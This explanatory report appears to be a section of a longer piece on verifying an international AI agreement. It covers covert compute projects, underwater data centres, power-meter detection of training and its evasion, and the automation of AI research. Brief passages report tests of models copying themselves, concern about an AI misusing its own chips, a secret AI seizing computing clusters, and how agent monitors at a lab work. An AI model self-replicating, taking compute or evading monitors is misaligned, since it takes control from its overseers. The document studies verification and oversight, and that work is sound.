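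The AI Futures Project accepts that published methods would reach covert projects. It wants regulators to steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training environments or methods that help only at large scale. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that design breakthroughs rarely seem to work with far less compute than the frontier uses. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues lend this some support, because transformers' advantage over the older LSTMs grew with the size of the training run.

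Even rare breakthroughs matter to an agreement that has to last ten years. Assuming a 5% chance of one each year, the chance of at least one over the decade is about 40%. One reader of the scenario pointed out that a single H100 may do about as many operations per second as a human brain, in which case 500,000 chips have the raw computing power of 500,000 people. Estimates for the brain differ by several factors of ten, and nobody knows how to use chips as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of hardware may not be a permanent barrier.

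Another reader proposed keeping the methods secret by restricting dangerous research to vetted scientists, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. A critic replied that both governments would then know the methods, and each could use them without telling the other. Secrecy would protect against companies and smaller states, but much less against the two governments most able to run a covert project.

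### Ageing chips and a small lead

One reader replying to the AI Futures Project thought that most chips break after about five years of use. If so, a secret project lasting more than ten years would have to replace its hardware at least once, and by then every new chip would be leaving the factory under joint supervision.

Chips need not all fail together, though. If a tenth of them broke each year, 59% would still work after five years and 35% after ten. Better methods could make up for those losses. Even if the compute needed for a given ability fell by only a factor of 1.5 a year, roughly the slowest rate researchers have estimated for recent years, each surviving chip could do 7.6 times as much after five years. The project as a whole could then do about 4.5 times as much as when it started, without buying any more chips.

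How much a covert project would gain depends on what other projects are doing. The AI Futures Project thinks that one with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, because the legal projects would be much larger and would keep improving. It thinks the outcome is less obvious under a stricter alternative, in which the world stops AI development and dismantles chip factories. A covert project that improved its methods by a factor of 10 or 100 while other projects were stopped might come within a few years of automating AI research.

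The reader who had proposed dismantling the factories thought that Plan A was the more vulnerable of the two. Under Plan A, a secret system that was smarter than any other might take over some of the enormous computing clusters and robot industry that the agreement had allowed others to build. Without those to take over, it would have to build its own, and other countries would see the construction and could bomb it. The disagreement is about how a small lead turns into power. A halt leaves a cheat less to seize, which helps if power requires factories and robots. It also gives the cheat time to build a better model, which is dangerous if that model is enough by itself.

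### Looking for a data centre under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could do a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, and whether other states would notice. Such a site would have half the computing power of the low end of the Plan A range.

They estimate it would need 150–200 MW and consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods covering 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Existing underwater data centres are much smaller. Microsoft's test pod, which operated off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, drew 0.24 MW, and a partly submerged Chinese facility near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

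Power and cooling look manageable, because submarine cables already carry far more electricity than this and cold seawater removes heat well. Repairs are the main obstacle. While training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many common faults need someone to clean or reconnect a part by hand. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but Teague and colleagues expect that to add a lot of expense and delay.

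They then considered three ways of detecting the site:

- **Heat.** In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat so well that the surface would warm by less than the natural variation of 0.3–0.5°C. In calm water the warming could be about 0.7°C, or as much as 2.4°C in summer, which might be noticeable.
- **Sound.** A listening buoy could probably hear the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A country's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometres from its coast, so a foreign navy would usually need permission or have to take a serious risk. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same pitch.
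- **Satellite images.** Satellites cannot see a pod 30 metres down, but they can see shipyards and the vessels that lay cables. Only about 60 cable-laying ships exist, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a site would need.

Teague and colleagues conclude that other states would be much more likely to notice the underwater site during construction or repairs than during normal operation. They consider underwater sites a less likely way to break a treaty than sites on land. Their figures are rough calculations, not results from trials at sea, and they do not estimate an overall probability of detection. A project with the 500,000 H100-equivalents assumed in Plan A would need five such sites, which would give other states five times as much marine construction to notice.

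### Recognizing training from a power meter

Inspectors who know about a data centre still have to find out what it is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether they could use a meter on the site's electricity supply to distinguish training from answering users' questions. The chips in a training run pause together about once a second to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Chips that serve users handle a changing mix of requests, so their power use is less regular.

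The meter must take at least two readings a second and be outside the operator's control. Slow or overheated parts make the signal's frequency drift, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a technique from sonar that finds the most probable path of a signal's frequency over time.

The tracker was tested on simulated five-minute recordings from a data centre where one main job accounted for 90% of the peak power and several smaller training jobs ran in the background. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected at least 96% of it. It raised a false alarm in 1% of the recordings without a large training run.

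They also tried eight ways of disguising the training. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of measurement still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, the same disguise raised the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93–267%. If that increase also held at large scale, a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would achieve only as much as an undisguised one with 136,000 to 259,000.

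A false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute period would produce about three false alarms a day at every innocent site, because a day contains 288 such periods. At the lower rate of 0.1% for each day of measurement, a thousand innocent sites together would produce about one a day, few enough for inspectors to follow up.

These results are promising but come only from simulated data. The meter detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off. Reinforcement learning may be harder to detect because the chips spend much of their time generating answers. Earlier studies cited by Kimpson and colleagues reached 97–98% accuracy on real chips by measuring much closer to the hardware, but disguised workloads cut one method's accuracy to 43–87% in the hardest cases. All of these methods need access to the site, so they can detect secret work at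 a declared data centre but cannot find an undeclared one.

### How secret nuclear programmes came to light

Governments have hidden large technical projects before, and nuclear programmes are the closest precedents. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began working on ways to enrich uranium. For about ten years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without discovering the secret work, some of which was in other buildings at the same site. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors much wider access, and information from a defector and from intelligence services helped them find the enrichment equipment. They photographed some of it on trucks as Iraqi officials tried to move it.

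Iran started researching centrifuges for uranium enrichment in the mid-1980s and began building a large enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000. The research had been secret for about 17 years and the plant for about two when an exiled opposition group publicly named the site in August 2002. Commercial satellite images published that December showed the construction.

Iran's next enrichment plant, Fordow, is inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Western governments believed construction was under way by 2006, while Iran said it began in 2007. The United States, Britain and France revealed the plant in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. American officials said they had been watching it for years. The public may therefore learn of a site much later than a rival does.

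Human sources and intelligence services did most to expose these programmes, and satellite images helped mainly once someone knew where to look. But the sample is biased because it leaves out programmes that nobody has found.

Whether an AI project could stay secret depends largely on how long it would have to. A single training run takes a few months, perhaps as many as nine, which is less time than any of these nuclear sites stayed hidden from the public. The covert project in Plan A would need more than a decade, about as long as Iraq kept its work hidden. If borrowed methods cut that to two or three years, the project would need to stay hidden only about as long as Natanz or Fordow did.

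The comparison with uranium enrichment fails in several other ways. Enrichment leaves tiny particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces, but training a model leaves no such residue. Centrifuges for enrichment have few other uses, whereas millions of ordinary customers use AI chips, so finding some is weak evidence of a secret project. Bombing an enrichment plant destroys machines that take years to replace, but a government could copy a finished model to another building within hours. However, AI is harder to hide in one respect because it uses more electricity. A centrifuge plant needs little, while 500,000 H100-equivalents would need at least 130 MW, even with the efficient chips expected in 2028.

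### Inspectors and informants

An agreement needs checks on the data centres each country declares and on whether it has others. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often substitute for monitoring technology that is not ready yet. That would help most at declared sites. Iraq's experience at Tuwaitha suggests that inspectors also need the right to enter places a government has not declared. Teague and colleagues argue that a state would attract suspicion if it refused to allow searches of the seabed.

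Kimpson and colleagues also mention whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which Baker and others discussed in 2025, but they caution that inspectors would have to trust people who work for the operator. Staff may lie out of loyalty or fear, but a secret project depends on all of them staying silent. Suppose 1,000 people know about a project and each has an independent 0.01% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is then about 10% in a year and 63% over ten years. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the chance of exposure is 63% in the first year. The chances are not actually independent, since one frightening punishment may silence everyone, and nobody has measured them for AI projects.

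The only direct estimate is informal. The reader who proposed dismantling the chip factories put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project in such a world at over 70%. The AI Futures Project is more confident about its own scenario. It expects both sides to be very sure by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they will have reliable lie detectors and ways to monitor AI work without revealing private data. Without such tools, it is less sure, but it still thinks other countries would very probably discover a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents.

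## Automated AI research on hardware already installed

A large gain in AI ability might not need the separate site that inspectors and informants would be looking for. AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. If they could do nearly all of it, models might improve quickly inside known data centres, and satellite images, electricity records and chip sales would show nothing unusual. This is the most serious objection to the belief that outsiders would see such a gain coming.

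### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how much of its research is done by AI. Its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

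Anthropic found that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It rated more than 90% of the work AL3 or above, and none AL5. It based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

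The 26% is a share of work, not a measure of speed. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The real gain could still be above 1.35 times, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

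Early direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research was weak. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. By August, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

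METR then studied the question from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, with access to information about training and computing capacity, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, they improved 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and concluded that growth in computing capacity did not explain the speed-up.

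Neither finding establishes a sustained doubling. Anthropic's statement was about the speed of research, while METR's was about how fast models improve, and METR's range extends well below a factor of two. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the gain, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Readers also have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought best supported its conclusions, saying the details could help other AI developers.

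### Whether labour can replace experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, just as human researchers do. Whether they can speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips depends on how far extra thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe progress with the formula

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

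A is the quality of the algorithms and Ȧ the rate at which it improves. K is the compute available for research, and L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. θ sets the overall scale, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and φ measures how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. F combines compute and labour into a single quantity of research effort:

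F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and a developer gets 100 times as much labour but no more chips. Research effort rises 30-fold if σ is 2, and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, effort almost doubles, and an unlimited number of researchers could not more than double it, because they would all be waiting for experiments.

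Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so L grows as A grows. If σ is above 1, progress on fixed hardware becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, explosive progress requires φ alone to exceed 1. A constant number of human researchers would then be enough to produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

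To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The first estimate of σ is 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

The second estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. As the largest models grow, an experiment near their size needs more compute, so its cost has risen faster than wages. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

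Neither result is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and experiments used the other 90%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but the second estimate could be badly distorted if it changed over time.

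The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size of a frontier run, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. That is a one-time gain, so to keep removing the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones behave.

### The argument for a software-driven acceleration

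Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth set out the case for rapid progress in a 2025 report for Forethought. They consider systems that could handle all of AI development, from choosing research questions to designing, running and interpreting experiments. Such systems might set off an intelligence explosion.

Davidson thinks this could happen without many more chips because some improvements depend mainly on clever ideas. Researchers can often improve a finished model through better post-training or tools without repeating the original training run. Abundant AI labour could speed up this kind of work most. More careful researchers could also get more from each experiment, although sceptics reply that someone must eventually test the ideas at full scale.

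Fixed hardware would limit progress less if automated research improved methods fast enough. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a threefold gain, the combined gain is 15-fold a year. To match that with no growth in compute, methods would have to improve about two and a half times as fast (ln 15 ÷ ln 3). This assumes that the methods work equally well without larger training runs.

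*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, estimates whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating with no growth in other inputs. The condition is

return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of efficiency on ability > 1.

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that both have tripled each year, which makes the term 1. They estimate the last term at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

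To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so even 9% is a generous estimate, and it is still below 15%. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

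That conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. Epoch's best guess for yearly efficiency gains is tenfold rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows its median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August.

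Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, and no improvement to it can cut the total by more than half. Some processes are also already close to their limits. For example, chips that run at 50% of their top speed can at most double their output.

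Training compute could be a limit too. In an extreme case that the economists describe, better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough training compute to use them, so progress on fixed hardware eventually stops. A developer would then have to build or rent more capacity, and the old signs of growth would return. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out such limits and covers only when AI labour can replace human labour. Even without those limits, making AI researchers cheaper is not enough by itself, because research also includes tasks that only people can do.

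Tests of AI agents on research problems give some reason for caution. In one public contest, people have cut the time needed to train a small language model by a factor of 33 in 82 successive steps. METR gave six AI models an already optimized version of the training program and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. A small gain on a heavily optimized program is weak evidence about newer research problems, but it is consistent with diminishing returns.

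### Moving chips between users

A developer can also get more research compute without anyone adding to the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20–30% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10–15%. A later survey by Epoch AI gives the following estimates for five developers.

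| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A single developer could therefore multiply its computing power several times by renting chips that others now use. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, for example, added nearly a quarter of the computing power it had in December 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

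Developers can also move chips between jobs. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users, so moving all of it to research would double the compute for research. If OpenAI put all the compute it had in December 2025 into one training run, it could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization, 12 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. It would have to stop serving around a billion users, who would notice immediately, but a smaller shift would be much less obvious.

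A developer can move its serving capacity to research only once, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that it may not control all the chips that run its models. Renting chips from others can push up prices. By May 2026, hourly rates for AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Prices can show that demand is growing, but not how buyers are using the chips.

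An AI system might also try to gain computing power for itself. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025, two leading models had success rates above 60% on tasks related to copying themselves to other computers. The tests used simplified, controlled settings, and the institute thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Newer models are more capable, so those results are a weak guide to late 2026. A system would also need a very large amount of outside computing power to add much to the million or more H100-equivalents that a leading developer already uses. Misuse of the chips a system already runs on may be the more direct concern, and only the developer or someone with inside access could easily detect it.

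### Who could notice from inside

People outside the company would have little evidence of such research. Much of an automated researcher's work is generating text and code, so a power meter might not distinguish it from serving customers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. It warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

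Staff would probably notice first, because they use new models before anyone else and see their own work change. But their impressions are hard to turn into a measurement. In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, far above METR's estimate of the speedup in the company's overall progress. Employees can be right about the speedup on a particular task and still misjudge its effect on overall progress.

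Automated monitoring produces more evidence than people can read. At Anthropic, software checks every action by its agents before they carry it out. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Both systems are designed to look for dangerous behaviour, but their records could also help an auditor measure how fast research is going.

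Auditors can combine such records with figures on compute and unreleased models, as METR did. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators would be well placed to spot an acceleration early. How much the public learns from them depends partly on Anthropic, which was able to remove evidence from METR's study.

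Cunningham and his co-authors suggest figures that companies could publish without revealing their methods. The most useful would be the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances produced by AI, and the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders have almost no data on spending on AI labour, which should rise early if automated researchers are becoming useful.

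Users learn about an acceleration only when a company releases the resulting model. If the best score on Epoch's index rose at twice its usual pace for six months, the best model would be about seven points above the trend. Outside testers could notice a gap that large, but only if they had access to the model. The index stayed close to its trend up to GPT-6 Astra, so it showed little of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, though the two measures are not directly comparable because Epoch's tracks the best model from any company. A company that kept its best models for its own researchers could move further ahead before users knew.
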